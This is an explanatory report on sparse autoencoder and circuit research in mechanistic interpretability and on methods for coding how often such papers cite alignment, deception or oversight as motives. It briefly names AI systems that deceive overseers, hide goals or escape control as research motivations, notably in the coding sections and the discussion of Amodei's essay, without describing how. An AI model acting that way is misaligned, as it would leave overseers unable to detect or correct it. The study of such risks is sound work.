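# Stated motivations and safety framing in academic sparse autoencoder and circuit papers

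## What are sparse autoencoder and circuit papers?

Sparse autoencoder papers and circuit papers are two kinds of machine-learning research that explain a neural network by looking at its internal parts. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) papers break the network's internal activity into a large set of simpler pieces, called features, that a person may be able to name. Circuit papers trace the components that carry out one behaviour. Both belong to the field of mechanistic interpretability. Some researchers in the field hope to catch AI systems that deceive the people overseeing them, while others want to explain or debug a model's decisions, or simply to understand how neural networks work.

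Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until a neural network performs well, rather than writing the network's rules by hand. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms, and divide the work of recovering them into three steps: split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. SAEs are a tool for splitting the network, and circuit analysis is mostly about how the parts work together.

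### Activations, neurons and features

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. At the end, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, the main list has 512 entries per token, and each entry is loosely called a neuron.

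Working out what each neuron stands for is difficult because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars.

The leading explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more properties of its input than it has neurons, so it represents each property as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, and the directions overlap a little. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, but the interference is small if most properties are absent most of the time, because few are then present together on any given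 token. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress its input features through a smaller hidden layer and found that it represented more features when the features were rarer.

In this literature, a feature is usually a direction in activation space that corresponds to something recognisable in the input or output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

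### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used about the plainest version there is. An encoder turns the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of coefficients $\mathbf{c}$, one for each feature in a learned dictionary, and a decoder adds the features back together in those proportions:

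$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{\top}\mathbf{c} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

Each row of the matrix $M$ is one dictionary feature $\mathbf{f}_i$, $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The dictionary normally has more features than the activation vector has entries. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

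$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1$$

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity penalty is a constant $\alpha$ times the sum of the coefficients. Without the penalty, an SAE could rebuild the vector using hundreds of features at once, which would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

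A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that activations have three entries and the dictionary has four features, each of length one:

- $\mathbf{f}_1 = (1,\ 0,\ 0)$, "French text"
- $\mathbf{f}_2 = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$, "legal terms"
- $\mathbf{f}_3 = (0,\ 0.8,\ -0.6)$, "dates"
- $\mathbf{f}_4 = (-0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, "computer code"

A token in a French contract produces the activation $\mathbf{x} = (3,\ 0.8,\ 1.9)$. With the offsets at zero, the encoder multiplies this vector by each feature and gets 3, 2, −0.5 and −1.16. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves $\mathbf{c} = (3,\ 2,\ 0,\ 0)$. The three numbers in $\mathbf{x}$ were opaque, but $\mathbf{c}$ can be read as "French, strength 3; legal, strength 2". The decoder then computes $3\mathbf{f}_1 + 2\mathbf{f}_2 = (3,\ 1.2,\ 1.6)$. This differs from $\mathbf{x}$ by 0.4 in one entry and 0.3 in another, so the reconstruction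 error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (3 + 2) = 0.05 and the total loss is 0.30.

Real SAEs do the same with thousands or millions of features, and the features have no labels. The penalty also rewards the SAE for making every coefficient a little too small. Later designs avoid this, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest coefficients. Training an SAE can take little compute. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on between 5 and 50 million activation vectors, and a run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

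### Circuits and activation patching

The standard example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

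GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one token's position to another's. Wang and colleagues identified 26 that together do most of the task. Three main groups of heads match the steps of the rule. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the sentence's subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence and make later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name. The 26 heads and the connections between them are the circuit, a subset of the network that, according to the researchers, carries out the behaviour.

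The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the clean sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence, here one that ends "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John".
3. Run it on the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run.

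If the output shifts back towards "Mary", the patched component carries information that separates the two sentences. Researchers usually measure the shift with the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after the patch. The patch has recovered 4.5 of the 6 points, a score of 0.75, where 1 means full recovery and 0 means no effect. Researchers repeat the third run for every head to find the ones that matter.

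Such maps need careful reading. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, damaging one changes nothing, so a test of necessity misses both. Patching also detects only what differs between the two sentences, so if both are in English, it would miss a head that registers the language.

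The results also depend on how the sentence is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods, replacing the repeated name and adding random noise to it, and found that they flagged different sets of heads. When scored by logit difference, each method found only one of the three name movers. Wang and colleagues had needed path patching, a finer variant that changes the signal along a single route between components, and a good deal of manual inspection.

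SAEs and circuit analysis can be used together. Cunningham and colleagues ran the names task on another model and patched SAE features instead of attention heads, and newer work describes whole circuits in terms of features.

### Probes and steering

These papers also often use probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as the grammatical role of a word. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

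Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, typically by adding or subtracting a direction. Barez and colleagues cite a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. They add that this direction need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

### What the experiments measure

SAE papers nearly always report reconstruction and sparsity. Besides measuring squared error, researchers can replace the model's activations with the reconstructed ones and measure how much its predictions worsen. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at one layer of Pythia-70M, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40, a considerable loss for a decomposition meant to stand in for the original. Sparsity is the average number of features active at once. It trades off smoothly against reconstruction, with no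 obvious best setting, which Cunningham and colleagues took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

Another common measure is how well a feature can be described. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 read a few passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. A second model then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A feature for the letter "W" scored 0.55, while one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. SAE features scored higher than neurons on average, although the advantage shrank in the later layers and almost disappeared by the last.

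The central measure for circuits is faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour survives when researchers disable everything outside the circuit. The names circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, but Wang and colleagues did not trust that number alone. When they disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. Yet a cruder circuit without the backups scored about as well on faithfulness. They therefore also tested completeness, meaning whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random but failed when they searched for the most damaging removals.

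None of these numbers measures safety by itself. An SAE could reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still have no feature for dishonesty, or have one that doesn't activate when it matters. Even a perfect faithfulness score for an account of how GPT-2 picks "Mary" doesn't show whether that account would help anyone audit a dangerous system. Barez and colleagues write that many interpretability studies assume mechanistic understanding leads to safer systems, and that this assumption is largely untested.

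### From the 2020 Circuits articles to the 2023 SAE papers

The ideas behind these papers are older than the name "mechanistic interpretability". Neuroscientists broke images into sparse combinations of learned features in the 1990s, and language researchers published many papers on probes between 2016 and 2019. Barez and colleagues trace modern mechanistic interpretability to the online journal *Distill*, where Chris Olah and colleagues began the "Circuits" programme in 2020. Those articles treated image networks as features connected by understandable algorithms. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues extended the approach to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionaries to a transformer's activations the same year.

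The toy model of superposition appeared in September 2022 and the names circuit in November. In a report on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed SAEs as a remedy for superposition. Cunningham and colleagues built on their proposal in September 2023. A month later the AI company Anthropic published "Towards Monosemanticity", which also applied dictionary learning to a language model. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. The growing number of papers came from two overlapping research communities.

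Researchers give different reasons for this work. Bereska and Gavves count a strong motivation towards AI safety among the field's distinguishing features. Sharkey and colleagues list both scientific and engineering goals, and Barez and colleagues include curiosity, under its own heading, as a reason to do the research. Researchers have used the names task for several of these purposes. Cunningham and colleagues introduced their paper with the risk that AI systems might deceive people. In the same month, Zhang and Nanda mentioned fixing model errors, steering outputs and explaining emergent behaviour. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for choosing the task: the answer is a single token, the sentences are easy to vary, and there is earlier work to compare with.

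So researchers can present the same experiment as a way to make models safer, as a way to explain them, or as a matter of curiosity, and readers can't tell which from its design alone. This report examines how often researchers give safety as their reason, which researchers do so, and whether their experiments have any bearing on it.

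## What reasons do the papers give, and how can the reasons be coded?

Researchers give about seven kinds of reason for SAE and circuit work, two of which concern safety. They state a narrow safety motive when they name alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend), deception, hidden goals, loss of control, or oversight (people or tools checking what a system does and correcting it). They state a broad safety motive when they name nearer-term harms such as toxic output, bias, privacy leaks or jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). The other five are trust and explainability for users or regulators, debugging and control, scientific understanding, discovery (learning about the world from what a model has learned), and fixing a flaw in the method itself.

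To count such reasons, researchers use content analysis, sorting texts into categories by a codebook, a set of written rules that should lead different readers to the same answer. The counts cover only stated motivations. Authors may worry about deception and never mention it, or mention it because they expect reviewers to care. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, warning that their review, which has more than 25 authors, need not reflect the views of any one of them.

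### How authors mix their reasons

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, covers most of the range of motives. Amodei worries that AI systems may learn to deceive people or seek power without anyone being able to detect it, which is a narrow safety motive. He also hopes that researchers who can see inside a model could block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it holds, which is a broad safety motive. His other examples are mortgage lending, where the law requires an explanation for each decision, and biology, where accurate predictions about DNA and proteins teach scientists little if they can't see the patterns behind them. His long-run aim is a "brain scan" that would serve both safety and debugging by showing a model's tendency to lie along with its ordinary strengths and weaknesses.

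The essay also exposes two problems for a codebook. The jailbreaks that Amodei has in mind could help someone build biological or cyber weapons, which is hardly less harmful than deception. Coders therefore have to separate narrow from broad motives by the source of the harm, not its severity. The source is either a system that pursues the wrong goals or escapes correction, or a system that produces harmful output. Amodei also writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. This reason fits none of the seven kinds, so coders need an "other" category.

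Sharkey and colleagues spread their reasons more evenly across five goals: monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying their mechanisms, predicting their behaviour in new situations, improving their training and operation, and extracting knowledge that people lack. To illustrate the last goal, they ask what biologists could learn about protein folding from a model that predicts protein structures, and what doctors could learn from an AI that reads scans better than a person. Only monitoring is plainly a narrow safety motive. Modifying a model, for example, could mean removing a tendency to deceive or correcting its arithmetic.

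They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Under this definition, scientific understanding and control overlap, so a coder who had to pick one would choose more or less arbitrarily. It is better to allow several codes per paper.

Bereska and Gavves open their abstract with value alignment and end it with preventing catastrophic outcomes. Their description of the field includes a safety motivation, so using it to select papers would be circular: the selection would favour papers with a safety motive, and the count would then find one in most of them. Selecting papers by method (training an SAE or tracing a circuit) avoids this.

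*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), from a conference on AI, ethics and society, gives its reasons in a different order again. It compares the interpretability researcher to a physicist who wants to explain the weather. The aim is to explain how networks generalise, meaning how they use regularities in their training data to handle new cases. The paper is a work of philosophy with no SAE or circuit experiment of its own. Its introduction gives several reasons in a few lines. One sentence says that understanding networks permits interventions "important for AI Safety, AI Ethics, and AI Cognitive Science", and the next adds better performance and debugging.

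Authors who set out to repair a method usually have an immediate reason and a more distant one. Zhang and Nanda's immediate reason was to make activation patching more reliable, and their more distant reasons included fixing model errors. Unless the codebook requires coders to record both kinds of reason, one coder will file such a paper under method repair and another under debugging, without either having misread it.

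### Four strengths of framing

A list of motives treats a paper devoted to deception and a paper with one stray reference to it as the same. A codebook can separate them by recording how prominent each motive is:

| Strength | Rule for the coder |
|---|---|
| Main purpose | The authors state the paper's central question in terms of the motive |
| One reason among several | At least one full sentence explains how the work would serve the motive, alongside other reasons |
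| Passing clause | The motive appears only in a list, a subordinate clause or a run of citations |
| Absent | The motive appears in none of the sections that the coder reads |

By these rules, safety is the main purpose for Bereska and Gavves and one of several reasons for Sharkey and colleagues. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi it counts as a passing mention, because deleting the words "AI Safety" would not change their argument.

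The cut-off between these strengths can change a result more than any disagreement about individual papers. Suppose that in 100 papers safety is the main purpose of 10, one reason among several in 15, and a passing clause in 35. A researcher could accurately report that 10%, 25% or 60% of the papers "cite safety", depending on the cut-off. Studies that report different percentages may therefore differ only in their cut-offs.

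### Words with more than one meaning

Searching for words such as "alignment" is an unreliable way to code the reasons, because even the same authors use them in different senses. Bereska and Gavves write about aligning AI with human values and also about the geometric alignment of feature directions with neurons. Language researchers align sentences with their translations, and vision researchers align images with captions.

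"Safety" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a research field concerned with AI systems that escape human control, or a "safety-critical" setting such as a hospital or a car, where the danger is an ordinary mistake. "Trustworthy" is even vaguer, since an author may mean that a model is accurate, that users feel confident in it, that a regulator would approve it, or that it doesn't lie.

Even the word "deceiving" doesn't always indicate a safety motivation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it in a footnote, where deceiving humans in games is an example of what neural networks have learned to do, not a reason for the research. A search for "ethics" would match the conference name at the bottom of their first page.

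Rules like the following settle many of these cases in advance:

| Stated motivation | Count it when the authors expect the work to help people | Don't count, on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow safety | detect deception or hidden goals, keep AI systems under control, or oversee them | "alignment" of vectors, languages or datasets |
| Broad safety | reduce toxic output, jailbreaks, bias or privacy leaks | harmful prompts that serve only as test data |
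| Trust and explainability | give a user, court or regulator the reason for a decision | "trustworthy", with no hint of who would trust what |
| Debugging and control | find and fix errors, or change what a model does | interventions that serve only to test a circuit |
| Scientific understanding | explain how networks represent information or compute | "language understanding" as the name of a task |
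| Discovery in data | learn about proteins, disease or another outside subject | a new feature inside the model |
| Method repair | make SAEs or circuit analysis more accurate, cheaper or easier to check | a routine claim to beat earlier results |

### Coding by hand

The main precedent for coding by hand is *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021), which predates the SAE papers. It covers 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, half from around 2008 and half from 2018 and 2019. The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities presented as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature. They coded ten papers together until they agreed on everything, then went through the full set,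 adding new values as they found them.

They ended up with 59 values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and novelty in 77%, while none mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. They also graded how each paper connected its project to a need in society:

- 68% mentioned no such need.
- 17% mentioned one without explaining the connection.
- 11% explained the connection to some extent.
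- 4% explained it rigorously.

This scale measures the quality of the argument. A codebook for SAE and circuit papers needs both this scale and a separate measure of prominence, because authors can spend two paragraphs on deception without explaining how their method would detect it, or explain it carefully in two sentences.

Birhane and colleagues picked the papers for their influence instead of sampling at random, and the papers came out before SAE research on language models became common. The percentages therefore don't describe machine learning as a whole, let alone interpretability.

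Their checks on reliability carry over better. Pairs of coders read 40% of the papers independently. On whether a sentence expressed a given value, they agreed 87.0% of the time. That sounds high, but most values are absent from most sentences, so two careless coders would also agree often. Researchers therefore report kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

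$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two coders who each flag 5% of papers for deception at random will agree on 90.5% of all papers (0.95² + 0.05²). If coders who flag at that rate actually agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Birhane and colleagues obtained 0.45 for the values in each paper, using a variant of this measure, and 0.60 and 0.79 for their graded scales of societal need and negative impacts. Coders evidently found it easier to agree on a short scale with written steps than on dozens of values, which favours a codebook with a few motives and four levels of strength.

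### Different sections, different answers

When authors in that sample mentioned real-world uses, they nearly always did so in the introduction and seldom returned to them, so a coder who read only introductions would find more societal motives than one who read only conclusions. Birhane and colleagues also point out that authors typically write conference papers to win reviewers' approval. An introduction is therefore good evidence of what authors think their community values, but weaker evidence of why they did the work.

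Abstracts are short, so authors tend to leave out their secondary reasons. The abstract by Ayonrinde and Jaburi mentions explanation and understanding but not safety, which appears only in a passing clause in the introduction. A coder would correctly mark safety as absent from the first and as a passing mention in the second. Impact statements tend to have the opposite bias, because where a conference requires one, authors must discuss social consequences even if these had nothing to do with their choice of project.

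The best section to code depends on what is being counted. Abstracts are suited to counting the reasons authors put first, and introductions to counting every reason they offer. It is safest to code each section separately and publish the results side by side, with impact statements kept apart.

### Coding by machine

Reading papers line by line is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Birhane and colleagues tested keyword searches and basic classifiers and found that these missed new values and skewed the results towards values that are easy to spot. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They reduced the scheme to ten values and labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, each from a different abstract. They built word lists for each value, tested them on sentences they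 had held back, and applied them to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022.

The word lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that express the value) with recall (the share of sentences expressing the value that the method finds). They beat prompted language models on at least five of the ten values, although language models have improved a lot since. The two groups' results are compatible because sorting single sentences into ten common categories is easier than following an argument through a paper, and because computer scientists signal some values with stock phrases, such as "propose a technique" for novelty.

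The scheme would need changes before anyone could use it to study safety motives. It has one category for fairness, bias, privacy and ethics, but none for deception or loss of control. Rare motives would also be hard to test. The test set had about 310 sentences, so a motive present in 3% of them would supply only about nine examples. Jiang and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about full papers from their data, because they labelled only sentences from abstracts.

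The closest precedent for coding how authors talk about interpretability is an audit of papers on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a separate work from the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue that this text often fails to reflect the computation that produced the answer. To find out how many researchers rely on it anyway, they collected 1,000 papers from between April 2024 and June 2025 and had the language model GPT-4o place each one on a five-level scale:

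| Level | What the authors do with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|
| 0: no claim | Make no claim that it makes the model interpretable |
| 1: rhetorical | Mention interpretability only as framing |
| 2: presentational | Show the reasoning to people as an explanation, but rest nothing on it |
| 3: methodological | Build part of the method on the assumption that the reasoning is genuine |
| 4: safety or deployment | Rely on it for oversight, for detecting deception, or to argue that a system is safe to deploy |

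Two tests in the instructions separate framing from substance. A claim is rhetorical if deleting every word about interpretability would not change any contribution, method, experiment or conclusion. For levels 3 and 4, GPT-4o had to imagine that someone had proved chain-of-thought unfaithful and name the specific claim that would then be false. Both tests adapt easily to SAE and circuit papers. A coder can delete every sentence about safety and check whether anything in the method or results has to change. The result is separate from how prominent the safety framing is, since authors can make deception their main purpose and still run experiments unrelated to it.

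GPT-4o read up to 12,000 characters of excerpts from each paper, not the full text. A program took these from the abstract, the opening of the introduction, the discussion or conclusion, the limitations, and the text around any sentence containing a word from a list of interpretability terms. Papers with no such word automatically received level 0. GPT-4o had to quote its evidence word for word, record which section it came from, and choose the more cautious label when in doubt. These are good rules for any machine coder. The word list is riskier, because a program that searches only for "deception" and "alignment" would miss a paper describing a model that "hides what it knows".

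Barez and colleagues found that 21.7% of the papers were at level 3 or 4, meaning that part of the work would collapse if chain-of-thought were unfaithful. Only 3.1% were at level 4. They then classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two labels were within one level of each other for 80.0% of these papers. The false-positive rate was 14.3%, where a false positive is a paper labeled level 0 or 1 by hand and level 3 or 4 by GPT-4o.

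Agreement within one level is a lenient standard. A coder who labelled every paper "level 1" without reading any would meet it for 78.3% of the full thousand papers, because GPT-4o labelled that share level 0, 1 or 2. The standard also counts levels 2 and 3 as agreeing, although the headline figure depends on the boundary between them.

GPT-4o put 10 of the 100 papers at level 3 or 4 when the human reader did not. The human reader put nine of those 10 at level 0. If the 100 papers resembled the 1,000, GPT-4o would have put about 22 of them at level 3 or 4, so the human reader disagreed with nearly half of those labels. Barez and colleagues trace most of the disagreements to papers that use chain-of-thought inside a method, for example as a training signal, and contain words such as "explanation", "monitor" or "audit" without making any explicit claim about interpretability. A model coding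 papers for safety motives could easily make the same mistake, since researchers also monitor training runs and audit datasets.

### Correcting for the coder's mistakes

If a hand check shows how often a coder goes wrong, it is possible to correct the count. The correction needs two rates. Sensitivity is the share of papers with the motive that the coder flags, and specificity is the share of papers without it that the coder leaves alone. The flagged papers are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

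$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the coder's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, which would be respectable for this kind of work. If the coder flags 40% of the papers, the true share is 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%, so the mistakes hardly matter. If the coder flags 12%, the true share is 0.02 / 0.80, or 2.5%.

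Rare motives such as deception are the easiest to overcount, because papers without the motive far outnumber papers with it. If 5 papers in a set of 200 mention deception, the coder finds 4 or 5 of them but also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 195, adding 19 or 20 false positives. The coder then reports deception in about 24 papers, or 12% of the set, and about four in five of those are mistakes.

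When a motive is rare, the corrected share depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity, so a coder who misses some cases distorts it much less than one who applies the code slightly too often. In the 12% example, raising specificity from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the corrected share from 2.5% to 8.2%, while lowering sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.7 increases it only to 3.3%.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how far off the chain-of-thought audit might be. If we take the 14.3% false-positive rate as one minus specificity, the observed 21.7% falls to 8.6% with perfect sensitivity, or to 9.8% with a sensitivity of 0.9. Neither figure can replace the published one, because Barez and colleagues report no sensitivity and their false-positive rate leaves out papers at level 2. But the true share is probably well below 21.7% unless GPT-4o also missed many real cases. The 3.1% at level 4 is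 even less certain, because false positives in only about 3 of every 100 papers could produce it without any real cases.

### Sampling error

Chance adds a further error when researchers code only a sample of the papers. For a share $p$ in a random sample of $n$ papers, the usual 95% interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a motive appears in 10% of 200 sampled papers, the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 14%. With 1,000 papers, it is about 8% to 12%. Coding every relevant paper would eliminate sampling error but not coding mistakes.

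Correcting for coding errors also widens the sampling margin. In the example with 12% flagged, the sampling margin is about 4.5 points either side. The correction divides it by 0.80, so the corrected estimate of 2.5% has a margin of 5.6 points, and the true share could be anything from zero to about 8%. Even this range assumes that the specificity is exactly 0.9. If the researcher estimated it from 90 papers that lack the motive, it could plausibly lie between 0.84 and 0.96.

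For rare motives, reading the papers is therefore better than relying on a formula. If a machine flags 24 out of 200 papers, the list is short enough for two people to check every paper on it against the codebook, which removes most of the false alarms. They can then read a random sample of the unflagged papers to see whether the machine missed many.

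## How often do the papers cite alignment, deception or oversight?

No one appears to have published a count of how often SAE and circuit papers cite alignment, deception or oversight. Researchers have counted how many conference papers deal with explainability, how many of those deal with mechanistic interpretability, and how many papers at the same conferences are about AI safety. Both interpretability and safety research have grown fast since 2023. But these counts cover topics rather than motives, so they are consistent with a safety motive in nearly all SAE and circuit papers or in only a few.

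### Impressions without counts

Reviewers of the field describe researchers' motives mostly from general knowledge. Barez and colleagues write that AI safety motivates "many studies" in mechanistic interpretability, and cite three. Those examples show that some studies have this motive, but not how common it is.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, go further and say the field's primary goal is to enhance AI safety and foster trust. A codebook would list safety and trust as separate reasons, since a hospital may want to trust a model's diagnosis even if it isn't worried that the model has hidden goals. They also describe mechanistic researchers and language researchers as two communities united by the goal of AI safety. That doesn't fit well with the language researchers' early papers on probes, many of which were about grammar.

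Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, offer another explanation for the field's growth. They argue that as developers bring large models into medicine, law and national security, safety and regulation will require explaining why a model produced a particular output. This is closer to the trust and explainability motive than to a concern about deception. It is their interpretation, because their data are topic labels and don't include authors' reasons.

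### Explainability papers at three conferences

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count of recent explainability papers and argue that the field needs clear definitions and tests more than new methods. They searched abstracts from the three main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024, and ICLR in 2024 and 2025) for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable". They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to select the papers that were mainly about explaining machine-learning models, which left 617.

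Gemini answered 20 yes/no questions about each one. The questions concerned what the authors claimed, not whether the claims were correct, which is also the right approach for a study of stated motives. These are the answers most relevant to SAE and circuit research, averaged over the six conference editions:

| Claim in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Its main contribution is a new method | 77% |
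| Its experiments demonstrate a concrete downstream impact | 76% |
| Its experiments test whether explanations are faithful to the model | 56% |
| It is mainly about concept-based explanations, including SAEs | 31% |
| It is mainly about mechanistic interpretability | 19% |
| It formally defines interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| It includes a user study | 11% |

Downstream impact is the closest measure of motive, but a poor one. The question gave Gemini three examples: debugging models, improving their performance, and identifying spurious correlations, which are accidental patterns a model has learned to rely on. Gemini would presumably answer "yes" both for a paper that uses SAE features to block jailbreaks and for one that makes an image classifier more accurate. The 76% therefore can't be divided into safety and other purposes.

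The share of papers with safety motives could also be higher than 76%, because the question is about what the papers demonstrated in experiments. If a circuit paper opens with two paragraphs on deception and then tests only faithfulness, Gemini could correctly answer "no", even though the paper has a narrow safety motive.

None of the 20 questions mentions safety. Those not in the table cover topics such as mathematical theory, interactive explanations, new evaluation metrics, and applications to images, text or speech. The results don't cover alignment, deception or oversight because Moshkovitz and colleagues didn't ask about them.

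To check Gemini's accuracy, Moshkovitz and colleagues drew 25 random pairs of a paper and a question, answered them by hand, and agreed with Gemini on 22 (88%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 96%). There were 20 questions, so each was checked little more than once on average, and the accuracy on any particular question is unknown. Many questions also have lopsided answers, so always giving the more common answer to each question would match Gemini about 78% of the time.

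### The growing share of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability took up a larger share of the explainability papers each time a conference came round again:

| Conference | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2023 and 2024 | 17.7% | 23.4% |
| ICML, 2023 and 2024 | 7.9% | 17.3% |
| ICLR, 2024 and 2025 | 19.6% | 30.1% |

Gemini's mistakes could easily have shifted these levels, but the rise would remain as long as Gemini made mistakes at about the same rate each year.

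The percentages are consistent with about 20 and then 29 mechanistic interpretability papers at NeurIPS, 3 and then 14 at ICML, and 18 and then 49 at ICLR, or about 133 in all. That is nearly 22% of the papers. The published average is lower, at 19%, because it gives each edition equal weight, even though ICML 2023 contributed about 38 papers and ICLR 2025 about 163.

It is harder to say how many of the 617 papers used an SAE or traced a circuit. SAE papers belong to the concept-based category, which also includes other ways of explaining a model through human concepts. Circuit papers belong to the mechanistic interpretability category, which also includes many other kinds of work. The two categories overlap, since authors can present an SAE paper as both. Together they cover at most about half of the 617 papers, and SAE and circuit papers could make up much less than that. The search would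 also have missed any paper on "circuits" or "sparse features" whose abstract contained none of the four search words.

Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same procedure to two other 2025 conferences. They found that 79 of 2,871 papers were relevant at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and 108 of 1,978 at ACL, a language-research conference. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 7.7% of the relevant papers at CVPR and 26.8% at ACL. A count of motives at one conference could therefore misrepresent the others, because language and vision researchers have different uses in mind for the same methods.

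### What 34 practitioners wanted from explanations

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project of theirs. Of the 43 who replied, nine had used only models that are simple enough to read directly, so the main results cover the other 34. They could choose more than one goal:

| Goal of the explanations | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding patterns in a dataset | 20 | 58.8% |
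| Enhancing trust | 20 | 58.8% |
| Debugging and improving a model | 18 | 52.9% |
| Complying with regulations | 3 | 8.8% |

These goals correspond to discovery, trust and explainability, and debugging. Safety isn't among the published answers, but that doesn't mean the respondents didn't care about it. Someone who wanted to check a model for deception might have ticked "enhancing trust" or "debugging", or neither.

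Only four of the 34 respondents had used mechanistic interpretability. Twenty-four had worked with feature attribution, which scores each part of an input, such as a word or a patch of an image, by its contribution to the output. Even if the survey had offered a safety goal and none of those four had chosen it, such a small sample could not rule out a safety motive among about half of all mechanistic interpretability researchers.

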